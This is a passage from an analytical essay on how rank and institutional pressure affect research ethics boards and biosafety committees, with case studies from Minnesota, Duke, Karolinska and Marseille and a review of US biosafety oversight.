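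Both complaints can be true, because a board has the same formal power over every applicant but some applicants are better able to resist it. A junior researcher has to make the changes the board requests and wait, while a professor who brings in large grants can complain to the dean, who may pressure the board or send the work elsewhere. Boards also use their power mostly to demand revisions. One chair, whose board reviewed mainly low-risk social science, said it had never told anyone they couldn't do a study. A board could therefore be strict about consent forms and still hesitate to stop a senior colleague's dangerous trial.

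The interviews are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Klitzman didn't speak to investigators at the same institutions or compare how boards treated applicants of different rank. A more informative study would compare the changes boards demand from junior and senior investigators, and how long the reviews take, for studies of similar risk.

### Closed meetings and missing measures

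Most of this evidence comes from board members' reports about themselves. Respondents may understate their own rule-breaking, as 2 Minute Medicine notes about the 2014 survey, and they can't report biases they are unaware of. Most of Klitzman's 46 interviewees ran boards, and only one was a community member.

Direct observation would help, but many boards refuse it. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* describes how Charles Lidz and his colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten academic medical centres, covering 104 applications. About half of the boards they approached had declined. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers approached 49 boards that review studies for many sites at once. Only ten agreed to both interviews and observation, and the four largest commercial boards refused to take part. The boards that let researchers in may well be more confident than the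 others, and members may behave better when they are being recorded.

A more basic gap is that nobody has an accepted measure of whether IRBs protect people. The surveys can show that fewer members felt pressure in 2014, but not that subjects were safer as a result. Federal inspections check only whether boards follow the regulations, and they are rare. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the US health department, inspected an average of seven boards a year from 2010 to 2021, out of more than 1,600 organisations with boards reviewing such research. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133. GAO's experts recommended rules on members' conflicts of interest, but some said there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

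GAO recommended that the two agencies bring experts together to find ways of measuring effectiveness. It suggested, for example, auditing meetings or sending boards mock protocols, much as Goldman and Katz did in 1982. The agencies held public meetings on this in 2023 and 2024. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the health department adopted no new measure. In December 2025 the department told GAO that staff cuts at OHRP would also slow its work on deciding how many boards to inspect.

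## How did prominent medical researchers get past ethics review?

In the four cases below, from Minnesota, Duke, the Karolinska Institute and Marseille, researchers either already had a committee's approval or never sought approval that properly covered the work, so for the most part no one overruled a committee. Their rank mattered more afterwards, when other people objected and someone had to decide whether to listen.

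### Minnesota: consent under a court order

In November 2003 Stephen Olson, a psychiatrist at the University of Minnesota, enrolled a 26-year-old patient named Dan Markingson in a trial comparing three antipsychotic drugs. Olson ran the trial locally and was also treating Markingson. His co-investigator, Charles Schulz, chaired the psychiatry department. A court had agreed not to commit Markingson to an institution as long as he followed his treatment plan, so he had reason to fear being committed if he refused to join the trial. He killed himself in May 2004, while still in the study.

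The university's IRB had approved the trial. Federal rules require researchers to obtain consent without coercion and boards to make sure that vulnerable subjects have extra safeguards. But the board reviewed a protocol, while Olson's team judged whether each patient was fit to consent. The team also had a financial reason to keep patients enrolled. Scientific American's *A Clinical Trial and Suicide Leave Many Questions* puts the study's value to the university at $327,000, including more than $15,000 for Markingson, to be paid in full only if he completed the trial. The article infers that money significantly influenced both psychiatrists, though the payment terms show only that they had an incentive.

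Markingson's mother, Mary Weiss, repeatedly warned that he was not improving. There is little evidence that the study team followed up adequately, according to *Who was Dan Markingson*, which summarises a 2015 report by James Nobles, Minnesota's Legislative Auditor. The Minnesota Daily reports that the state found the university's own review after his death "superficial" because the reviewers had not looked at any medical records or at information about how he died.

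For years the university answered critics by saying that earlier inquiries had cleared it, including a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection reported in 2005. Scientific American calls the claim of exoneration "not quite accurate" and the FDA's review remarkably superficial. The university's more substantial defence is that nobody can show the trial caused the suicide. Kelvin Lim, the psychiatry department's vice chair of research, told the Minnesota Daily that other factors may have contributed.

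The most persistent objector was Carl Elliott, a professor in the university's bioethics centre. He asked the university for a new review several times, and it refused. He worked outside the psychiatry department, so its leaders had little power over his career. In December 2013 the Faculty Senate passed a resolution calling for an external review, and the university's president, Eric Kaler, put the vice president for research in charge of arranging it, as the Minnesota Daily reports.

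In findings published in February 2015, the external reviewers concluded that the university had reviewed studies inadequately and that a "climate of fear" existed in psychiatry (Couzin-Frankel, 2015, *Human Subjects Protections Under Fire at the University of Minnesota*). Staff described intimidation by researchers and said they feared retaliation if they spoke up. The medical IRBs also had too few members with the expertise to judge the science. MPR News' *U of M policies protecting human research subjects are weak* (2015) adds that university personnel attributed the fear to "a few researchers" and commonly doubted their leaders' commitment to protecting subjects.

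These findings are good evidence of patronage from 2011 to 2014, the period the reviewers examined. Markingson enrolled about a decade earlier, so the findings can't show that fear kept anyone quiet in 2003.

Kaler said he was gratified that the reviewers had found no legal or compliance violations. Elliott (2015), in *Responses to review show U still downplaying problems in human research protection*, accused him of playing down a damning report. In March, the Legislative Auditor reported serious ethical problems and conflicts of interest in the Markingson case and criticised university leaders for refusing to acknowledge them. The university then suspended enrolment in the psychiatry department's drug trials, a step that 1boringoldman, in *making sense…*, attributes to the auditor's report. Schulz stepped down as chair that spring.

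In its *Letter to HHS Secretary Regarding Failure of OHRP to Launch Investigation*, Public Citizen protested that the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had declined to open a formal investigation or to make the university suspend trials that its IRB had not reviewed adequately.

The reforms covered the whole University of Minnesota. The university says it carried out a work plan between June 2015 and December 2016 to address 63 recommendations from the external review. In its last formal report to the legislature, it said nearly all the recommendations would be in place by the end of 2016, apart from a new electronic system for the IRB. Since 2009, state law has also limited the ability of drug trials to enroll people in Markingson's legal position.

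### Duke: a critique that the reviewers never saw

In 2006 Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, and his senior collaborator Joseph Nevins published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would work on a patient from the activity of genes in the tumour. Nevins had co-founded Duke's programme in this field, and Potti had joined his laboratory two years earlier. In 2007 and 2008 Duke opened three trials in which these predictions helped choose patients' drugs. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015) reports 117 patients, but the enrolment figures that Duke supplied for the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) add up to 127.

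At Duke, a protocol committee at the cancer centre normally judged the science of a cancer trial, the IRB judged the protection of patients, and an independent committee monitored the results. The Institute of Medicine found a weakness in each of these checks. The protocol committee had apparently relied on the journals' decisions to publish the underlying papers, and the IRB relied on the protocol committee for scientific review. Duke's genome institute, where Nevins and Potti worked, oversaw the trials in place of the cancer centre and set up its own monitoring board. One member of that board had collaborated with some of the lead investigators on closely related research, and Duke's conflict-of-interest process missed this.

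The IRB had also decided that the tests did not need an FDA exemption for experimental devices. When the FDA wrote in 2009 that they did, the investigators changed the protocols and asked the agency whether they still needed one. The board received no answer and concluded that they did not. The FDA later said that its drug centre had no record of receiving Potti's letter.

Reviewers at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much US cancer research, reached a different conclusion about the same kind of test. In 2009 they rejected a proposal from a group outside Duke to use six of the Duke tests in a lung cancer trial, after noticing that it described the tests differently from the studies meant to validate them. They had no reason to protect Duke's reputation or a colleague's, but they also had strong statisticians, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

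#### The student's warning

Bradford Perez, a third-year medical student in Potti's laboratory, had seen the problem early in 2008. A predictor should be tested on data that weren't used to build it. Perez wrote that the laboratory was instead removing samples that didn't fit and reporting how well the predictor fit the rest as validation. Potti told Perez that he took such doubts as a personal insult.

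Perez set out his concerns in a three-page memo that reached several deans. Emails published by The Cancer Letter show that the deans let Nevins investigate his own protégé's work. In one email, Perez wrote that Nevins had placed the matter somewhere between sloppy research and fraud, and had asked him not to send his letter to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which was funding Perez's year in the laboratory. Perez took his name off the papers and spent an extra year in medical school. Duke says that it supported him throughout and that he remained a valued member of its medical community.

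#### The outside review

The trials continued until autumn 2009. By then Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had spent almost three years trying to reproduce the Duke results. In September they published a paper warning that the tests might be steering patients to the wrong drugs. NCI contacted Duke, which suspended the trials and had its IRB commission a review from two outside statisticians.

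Duke kept the reviewers' names secret to protect them from reprisals, and it intended to give them all the data and software. In early November, during the review, the Duke team posted new data online. Baggerly examined the data and found that all the samples used for validation were mislabelled. He sent a report to Duke officials on November 9, but they did not pass it on because the university's leaders worried that it might "bias" the reviewers.

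The Institute of Medicine also found signs that the investigators had influenced what the reviewers believed. The reviewers agreed in their report with Nevins and Potti that one test could not endanger patients because no trial was using it, but a Duke lung cancer trial had been using that test to choose treatments since 2007. The Cancer Letter says that senior officials let Nevins, whose own work was under review, decide which criticisms and documents the reviewers saw.

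The reviewers concluded that the methods were "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the published results. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. Sally Kornbluth, then Duke's vice dean for research, later told the Institute of Medicine that the outcome would have been different if Duke had told the reviewers to consult Baggerly or Lisa McShane, the NCI statistician who was studying the tests.

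NCI could not judge the review because it had not seen the data that Duke gave the reviewers. In April 2010 NCI discovered that it was partly funding one of the trials, and used that funding as grounds to demand the data and computer code. It could not reproduce the results. In July The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar, and a week later Duke suspended the trials again. That October Duke told NCI that several of the validation datasets were corrupted, and then closed the trials for good.

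The Cancer Letter says the trials stopped in July only because of the false credential. The timing supports this, but NCI had already asked Duke for the original data in June, and the evidence of corrupted data might have ended the trials a few months later anyway. Even so, a lie on a CV stopped the trials faster than three years of statistical criticism had. Any administrator could understand the lie, whereas Duke's leaders had taken the criticism for a dispute about obscure methods.

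#### Answers and aftermath

A federal investigation found that Potti had falsified data, including by reversing the recorded treatment responses of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015). He neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to federally funded health research. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) points out that the findings left out the university's responsibility. In 2019 Potti was practising at a cancer centre in North Dakota, according to The Chronicle's *Government report says former Duke researcher faked data for 39 papers* (2019), an article about a different Duke researcher.

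Nevins told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he had thought he was addressing the criticisms and that he regretted not recognising the problems earlier. The federal findings name only Potti. Nevins retired in 2013, and Duke settled a lawsuit over the trials in 2015.

In August 2025, *The Boston Globe* examined the role in the case of Kornbluth, by then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She replied that she had been new to administration and had learned that investigations must be "entirely independent from those who undertook the research", according to The Tech's *Boston Globe publishes article about Kornbluth’s handling of cancer research scandal* (2025).

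### Karolinska: surgery that nobody sent for review

Duke's leaders withheld evidence from their outside reviewers. At the Karolinska Institute, the Swedish medical university that awards the Nobel prize in medicine, an outside investigator did reach a damning conclusion, but the vice-chancellor rejected it.

The Karolinska Institute recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon already famous for a windpipe transplant, as a visiting professor in 2010. He also worked at the neighbouring Karolinska University Hospital. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients there plastic windpipes seeded with their own stem cells, and all three later died.

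Swedish law required an ethical review board to approve research on people. Macchiarini and his colleagues did not apply, because they treated the operations as last-resort care. Kjell Asplund, a physician who led the hospital's inquiry in 2016, concluded that the operations were research and should have gone to a board. Doctors need some freedom to try unproven treatments on dying patients, and no ethics board can meet in an emergency, but the team had planned these operations and published the results as a scientific advance.

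In 2014 four doctors at the hospital compared Macchiarini's papers with the patients' records and reported that the papers made the results look much better than they were. Hospital managers accused the doctors of breaching patients' privacy by reading the records. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, to investigate, and in May 2015 he found that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Macchiarini disputed this. In August the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, ruled that Macchiarini had been careless in places but had not committed misconduct.

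Hamsten had the authority to overrule Gerdin, because Swedish universities then decided such cases themselves and Gerdin could only advise. He also ruled openly and gave reasons, so the override was at least partly legitimate by the standard set out earlier. But he was judging whether Macchiarini was a fraud while heading the institute that had hired Macchiarini, extended his contract and shared in his fame.

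A Swedish television documentary made the ruling untenable in January 2016. Hamsten resigned the next month, saying he had probably misjudged Macchiarini, and the institute dismissed the surgeon in March. Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, led a separate inquiry into the institute. He found that its leaders had hired Macchiarini despite warnings from referees and kept him on despite later warnings. In 2018 a new vice-chancellor found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct and also criticised some of the whistleblowers for their part in papers they wrote with him.

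Macchiarini has always denied committing a crime and says he was trying to save his patients' lives. In 2023 an appeal court convicted him of gross assault against all three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Since 2020 a national board has judged serious misconduct allegations at Swedish universities, so a vice-chancellor can no longer clear a star professor in this way.

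### Marseille: one approval number, 248 studies

The microbiologist Didier Raoult was the founding director of IHU Méditerranée Infection, a research hospital in Marseille. He became world-famous in 2020 for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. The attention led outside scientists to read his institute's earlier papers.

In 2023 Fabrice Frank and colleagues published an analysis of 456 of the institute's studies. They found that 248 cited the same ethics approval number, although the studies differed in subject, samples and even country. Another 39 involved people but gave no approval number. Under French law, research on people must go to one of a set of official committees, which have received their cases by lot since 2016. An institute's own ethics committee cannot replace them, but the reused number came from a local committee.

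Raoult and the institute have replied that much of this work used stool or samples left over from ordinary care. They say French law did not require an official committee to approve such studies, and that one approval could cover a whole line of research. This is probably a fair defense of some of the papers. Many countries have lighter rules for research on leftover samples, and reusing an approval number doesn't prove that any particular study was illegal. The defense is weaker for studies that took new samples from volunteers, but an approval number alone doesn't show which studies did so. Frank and his colleagues worked from published papers, so they could not see how the institute decided what needed review.

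France's medicines regulator could inspect the institute directly. In 2022 it reported serious breaches of the rules on human research and referred the matter to prosecutors. Raoult left his post as director that year. In 2021, he and a colleague had filed a criminal complaint for harassment against Elisabeth Bik, a Dutch microbiologist, after she had publicly questioned dozens of the institute's papers.

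Journals have since retracted more than two dozen of Raoult's papers, including the 2020 hydroxychloroquine study. The publisher withdrew that study in December 2024, partly over doubts about its ethics approval. Raoult and several co-authors disagreed with the decision. A disciplinary body of the French medical profession also banned him from practising for two years from February 2025, in a case about his promotion of the drug rather than the reused approvals.

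### The four cases compared

The table sorts the cases by the routes of influence described at the start. Most cases involved more than one route, so choosing the main one is a matter of judgment.

| Case | Main route | Other routes | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Deference: the treating psychiatrist's team judged consent | Staff feared retaliation | Faculty vote, external review, state auditor |
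| Duke | Control of what reviewers saw | Trials bypassed the cancer centre's oversight | NCI's reanalysis and a false CV |
| Karolinska | Routing around review: surgery counted as care | Override of an outside finding; retaliation | Television documentary |
| Marseille | Routing around review: one approval covered many studies | Choice of reviewers: a local committee | Outside critics, regulator, journals |

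A rule like section 46.112, which stops officials from approving a study that an IRB has not approved, would have made little difference in these cases. The boards at Minnesota and Duke had approved the trials. At Karolinska, and in many of the Marseille studies, the researchers decided for themselves whether their work needed a particular committee's approval.

The objectors who eventually prevailed tended to have jobs that the accused could not threaten. Baggerly and Coombes worked in Texas, Elliott was a professor in another department, and Frank's group did not work for Raoult. Perez and the four Karolinska doctors knew more because they had access to the laboratory or the medical records, but they were also easier to punish. An institution that listens only to secure outsiders will therefore learn of problems late. At Duke, Perez wrote his memo about 18 months before the trials were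 first suspended.

### Learning only from scandals

These four cases were chosen because review failed in them, so they can't show how often it fails. Estimating that would require knowing how many similar trials eminent researchers ran in the same years, which could be forty or forty thousand. Successful reviews are mostly missing from the record, because reviewers who make a famous professor redesign a dangerous trial seldom get publicity for it.

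The cases also cannot show that eminent researchers get past review more often than others, because fame affects which failures become known. In a hypothetical example, review fails in 1% of studies regardless of who leads them, and eminent researchers lead 10,000 of 100,000 studies. They then account for 100 failures, and everyone else accounts for 900. If journalists uncover half of the failures involving eminent researchers but only one in 20 of the rest, the public hears of 50 failures involving eminent researchers and 45 involving others, even though eminence had no effect on review.

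The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because powerful people may be better at hiding failures. Exposure often depends on luck. Baggerly and Coombes could check the Duke work because much of the data was public and colleagues had asked them to look at it. If Potti had not lied about a scholarship, the trials might have continued longer.

The Institute of Medicine said it emphasised Duke partly because more public information existed about that case than about the others it studied, but its inquiry still missed an important warning. Duke told the inquiry that it had contacted all 162 of Potti's co-authors on 40 papers and that none had raised concerns before the university approached them. Perez was not among the 162 because he had taken his name off the papers. The inquiry concluded that no warning had reached the right people through Duke's whistleblowing channels, and learned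 otherwise only when The Cancer Letter made the memo public in 2015.

It is also hard to tell from a single case whether reviewers deferred to rank or simply made a mistake. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida ran a similar trial, and its protocol cited the Duke work. The protocol passed Moffitt's scientific review, its IRB and a Department of Defense review, and the trial enrolled four patients before closing in October 2009, shortly after NCI raised concerns. Nevins was not a senior colleague of the Moffitt reviewers. They may have deferred to his reputation or to the journals, but they may simply have lacked the statistical skill to see the problem, and Duke's committees may have lacked it too. The Institute of Medicine took the Moffitt trial as a sign that many of Duke's problems were probably not unique to Duke.

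The cases are better evidence of how influence works than of how common it is. They show that a university can commission an outside review and withhold the most important criticism from that review, and that a hospital can avoid ethics review by describing an experiment as treatment. Even without knowing how often these things happen, an institution can check whether its own rules allow them.

Estimating how common these cases are would require a sample of studies that weren't chosen for their outcomes. The surveys of IRB members come closest, but they measure whether members felt pressure, not whether the pressure changed their decisions. Auditors could draw high-risk studies at random from several institutions' files, including refused and withdrawn ones, and have outside specialists review them again without seeing the original decisions. If the original committees had missed serious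 faults more often in studies led by senior researchers, that would be much stronger evidence that seniority weakens review than another scandal would be. The audit would still miss work that never had an ethics file, such as Macchiarini's operations, so the auditors would also need to sample hospital records and published papers.

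## How independent are biosafety committees of the scientists they oversee?

Biosafety committees depend heavily on the scientists they oversee. Those scientists classify their own work, share an employer with most of the members and may be the only people on campus who understand the organism being studied. But there is little direct evidence that senior scientists exploit this dependence. Most of what outsiders have learned since 2004 concerns committees that seldom met, which scientists would have had little need to pressure, or committees that kept no record of their decisions.

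### How a committee reviews a protocol

Details vary between institutions, but a typical review has five steps, and a senior scientist can affect all of them.

1. Registration. The investigator decides whether the work falls under the NIH Guidelines and, if it does, sends the committee a protocol. At Virginia Tech protocols ran to between 50 and 100 pages, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). If the investigator doesn't register the work, the committee may never hear of it.

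2. Risk group. The investigator makes the first assessment of how dangerous the organism is. Biologists sort disease agents into four risk groups according to how badly they harm people, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists. Altered organisms are harder to place, because a genetic change can make the parent organism more dangerous or less. The person who best understands the change is often the one who wants to make it.

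3. Containment. The investigator also proposes a biosafety level (BSL), a set of precautions that runs from BSL-1, for work with little hazard, to BSL-4, for the deadliest pathogens. The committee must make its own assessment, but higher levels need scarcer and more expensive laboratories, so the investigator has a reason to argue for a lower one. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gives an example from the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Researchers there handled DNA copies of the whole Ebola genome at BSL-3 with their committee's approval, although the Guidelines required BSL-4. NIH was funding the work and did not notice.

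4. Discussion and vote. The chair usually assigns the protocol to a member who knows the subject, and that member may work down the corridor from the applicant. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired Virginia Tech's committee, sent protocols to other institutions when nobody on his own campus had the right experience. Without outside help of this kind, a committee has only the applicant's word. The Guidelines bar members from reviewing their own projects but let them supply information on request, so an applicant can be both a member of the committee and its only expert on the organism.

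5. Amendment. Experiments change after approval, and the investigator is the first to judge whether a change matters enough to report. Some institutions let one person approve small changes. UMass Dartmouth does so for minor amendments that leave the biosafety level and containment alone, once the reviewer has confirmed having enough expertise and no conflict of interest. Several minor amendments in a row could still take a project a long way from what the full committee approved.

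A senior scientist probably has the most influence on a review when classifying the work, because the risk group and containment level shape everything the committee discusses afterwards. Even without pressure, a committee may accept a low classification because the applicant is eminent or because none of its members knows enough to question it.

### Were the committees meeting?

Edward Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. In January 2004 he faxed 390 institutions asking for the minutes of their last two committee meetings, which the Guidelines required them to give to anyone who asked. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that 82% of public universities, 79% of private universities and 45% of biotechnology companies replied. But only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones sent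 minutes showing that the committee reviewed protocols.

Utah State University replied that its committee had approved at least 48 protocols, but the committee had never met until it called an emergency meeting about Hammond's request. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted that he had written them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

A committee without minutes may still have reviewed the work. Rockefeller University said its committee had reviewed 161 protocols in four and a half years, mostly without meeting, and the Medical College of Wisconsin had many approval letters to support its claim that it had reviewed 222. NIH officials told Field that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that could be read in several ways. But an approval letter doesn't show whether anyone objected, and members who vote by email may never hear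 one another's doubts.

In 2006 Hammond asked every registered committee for three years of minutes. He and Margaret Race of the SETI Institute chose 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. Race and Hammond published an evaluation of the committees in 2008. The figures below are those Hammond gave Congress in 2007.

| Grants needing BSL-3 that the minutes showed the committee reviewing | Institutions |
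|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No such grants in the databases | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that he could verify full review at only 2% of these institutions. That overstates the problem a little, because 32 of them had no grants to check, which leaves 2 out of 68. A bigger problem is that 73% of the institutions did not routinely name the organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have reviewed every grant and still failed Hammond's test. The 27 institutions with no matches are harder to excuse, though poor minutes may explain some of them too. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reports the Sunshine Project's finding that, in a larger group of 439 committees, fewer than 5% allowed an "adequate" level of public oversight. This figure measures openness, and a secretive committee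 may still review research carefully.

Hammond was a campaigner, but researchers who surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found similar weaknesses. Undark reports that many responding committees did not train their members, and many let a few members approve research without the rest, which the Guidelines forbid. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the announcement of a 2008 Stanford talk, also cites survey data from hundreds of institutions as showing serious and continuing problems.

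Undark repeated Hammond's exercise on a small scale, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. The three meetings Undark's reporter watched were brisk and substantial, although the members knew a journalist was there. At one, New York University's medical centre had a lawyer and a press officer sit in the room with the reporter while the committee met online.

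NIH could cut off funds but rarely did. Field found that NIH had done so once in about 30 years, over a professor who took a gene therapy study abroad to avoid review. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to send him minutes. Eight then produced some minutes, while 17 left NIH's register. Many companies could leave without penalty because the Guidelines bind only institutions that take NIH money for this kind of research.

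Critics argue that an agency whose main business is funding research shouldn't also police it. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that NIH understands the science well enough to oversee it, but that it doesn't audit committees because auditing isn't a funder's role. NIH sometimes acted when it learned of a problem. After 2007, it made Virginia Tech's committee review all the relevant research on campus again.

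### Evidence of rank at work

Almost all of these findings show weak or inactive committees. They provide little evidence about whether rank affects review, because a committee that never meets treats senior and junior scientists alike. An institution may have neglected its committee to please powerful scientists, or because it considered the review a formality.

Adelman's experience is the clearest evidence of pressure from rank. He was still seeking tenure when he became chair at Virginia Tech, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough. Tenure requires the approval of senior colleagues, so this was a plain case of patronage. The researchers were used to "rubber-stamping", and some of the conversations became confrontational. Adelman came to believe that committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. His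 account is one person's recollection, and the committee he describes did not yield, so it shows that the pressure existed but not that it changed a decision.

North Carolina State University's chair was also a junior faculty member. When Hammond asked for minutes in 2004, the university could produce only an email in which the departing chair said he had personally reviewed and approved every protocol for the past year. This arrangement left him very exposed to pressure from senior colleagues, but there is no sign that any of them took advantage of it.

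Hammond also suspected that NIH itself deferred to prestige. The Venter Institute, a well-known genomics laboratory in Maryland, admitted to NIH in December 2004 that its committee had failed to review nine projects. After checking that the committee had since reviewed them, NIH closed the case in May 2005. The next month it announced that one of the scientists responsible for the unreviewed research would join a national advisory board on biosecurity. Hammond called the appointment a reward. It may show only that breaking the rules had not damaged the scientist's standing, which would also help explain why so few institutions took the rules seriously.

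Nobody seems to have asked biosafety committee members whether they had felt pressure to approve a project, a question IRB members answered in Campbell's surveys. A more recent national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, compared the committees' organisation, resources and practices with those of IRBs and animal-care committees. Adding a question about pressure to a survey like this would take almost no extra work.

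### Texas A&M: infections that the university did not report

Texas A&M University led a national centre for research on animal diseases, and its laboratories worked with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that federal law controls most tightly. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the select agent rules are legally binding. Laboratories must report infections and exposures to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also inspects the laboratories.

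In 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after experiments with an aerosol chamber. The university did not report the infection or several exposures to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC missed all of this in a routine inspection later that year. It also missed that the university was letting people without federal permission, including the infected researcher, handle select agents.

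The story came out because Hammond used the Texas public records law to request the university's accident records. He first received a single page. After months of letters and the involvement of the local district attorney, he had received about 3,000. The CDC inspected again in April and July 2007 and found further violations, including more unreported exposures. This is Hammond's own account, and he had a cause to promote, but the CDC's inspections support its main points.

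The case shows an institution protecting itself. The university had federal money and a national role to lose, and Hammond believes its lack of candour helped mislead the inspectors. But he doesn't describe a senior scientist pressuring the biosafety committee, or say what the committee knew. If the committee knew, its members would have had to report their own employer.

Publicity had some effect at other institutions. Two others in Texas that worked with select agents gave Hammond accident reports written after the scandal broke, and said that they had no record of any earlier incident. They probably hadn't been recording incidents, since it would have been extraordinarily lucky to have had none until April 2007.

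### Mpox: an approval that NIH denied

The second case concerns NIH's own laboratories. In 2022 Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), described an experiment to *Science* magazine. It would put genes from a deadlier strain of mpox (formerly called monkeypox) into one that spreads more easily. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about it that October.

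NIH and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, said that nobody had formally proposed or planned such an experiment. Officials and Moss also said that it had never taken place and was purely hypothetical, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. But in June 2024, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published an account citing minutes that showed NIH's biosafety committee had approved the proposal on June 30, 2015. The House committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) accuses the agencies of misleading it for nearly a year and a half.

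By then the department had conceded, in a letter of March 19, 2024, that the committee had "considered and approved" the proposal. The letter was quoted by The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of NIH. The approval is compatible with the claim that nobody did the experiment, since scientists don't carry out everything they get permission for. But the agencies were wrong to say that nobody had formally proposed the work. It is harder to establish whether officials knew this when they said it, and the staff who concluded that they were covering up worked for one party in an election year.

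The dispute was over what the agencies told Congress. The approval alone can't show whether the committee deferred to Moss, since its members may have thought hard about containment and been satisfied. It is more troubling that Moss, the committee and the officials who write the rules for such committees all worked for the same agency. The local approval also mattered more than usual, because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential, so the experiment fell outside the federal definition of gain-of-function research. ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On “Gain-Of-Function” Research By NIH* (2024) reports that the staff proposed moving final approval of gain-of-function research from NIH to a "wholly independent" body. Senator Edward Kennedy had made a similar proposal for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the major scientific organisations helped defeat it.

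### What could make the committees more independent?

Every committee must have two members from outside the institution. Undark found that these members are often scientists or biosafety specialists, which makes them poor representatives of the neighbourhood but may make them better reviewers. At Columbia University, an outside member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mixing. A neighbour without scientific training would have been less likely to think of the question, and an employee might have found it more awkward to ask.

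Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish their biosafety committees' minutes, which addresses the problem Hammond found. An institution can no longer hide an inactive committee by ignoring letters. If the 2015 minutes on mpox had been online, congressional staff could have found the approval themselves. Biosafety officers worry that publishing minutes could expose researchers to harassment and reveal where dangerous organisms are kept, and NIH allows redactions for such reasons.

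Minutes are much less useful against deference, because they don't record what members chose not to say. But they do make better research possible. Researchers could now repeat Race and Hammond's comparison without having to request minutes by fax. They could also count how many changes committees demand from senior and junior investigators whose work is equally hazardous.

Some universities forbid pressure on committee members. The University of Alabama prohibits faculty, staff and administrators from coercing, intimidating, retaliating against or overriding them. Offenders risk disciplinary review and the loss of research privileges. The policy is broader than most conflict-of-interest rules because it covers administrators and retaliation. But like the University of Nevada, Reno's policy, it offers less protection from the vice president for research, whose office appoints the committee.

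Alabama also requires faculty members on the committee to have tenure, which may do more good than the ban. Members with tenure don't need a senior colleague's vote to keep their jobs, as Adelman did. But the rule excludes younger scientists who may know the newest techniques, and tenured members still have friends and need collaborators. NIH's advice has been more relaxed about junior members. Its *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) notes that at many institutions service on the committee counts towards promotion and tenure. That is a sensible way to recruit members, but it may attract the scientists whose careers an angry professor could most easily harm.

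An institution can also hire a company to run its committee. By 2022 three companies together ran more than 1,000 committees, mostly for businesses and clinical trial sites. One of them charged about $6,000 a year and paid members around $150 a meeting. Members recruited this way don't depend on the applicant for tenure or laboratory space, but the company relies on the client for its fee. An executive at Advarra, another of the three, told Undark, though, that a reputation for rubber-stamping would hurt its business.

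Boston has gone further by requiring research at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to be approved by a committee convened by the city's public health commission, as well as by the institution's own committee. The city's reviewers don't work for the applicant or have the applicant's employer as a paying client, and a university can't opt out because their authority comes from a regulation. A Boston University official told Undark that the local rules slow research down without necessarily making it safer. The commission replied that its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight can't, but neither side offered figures. There is better evidence that local law gets committees to follow the rules on openness. In 2006 only two of the 20 largest independent US biotechnology companies had a registered committee and released its minutes, and both were in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city ordinance required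 compliance with the Guidelines.

### Where US policy stands in late 2026

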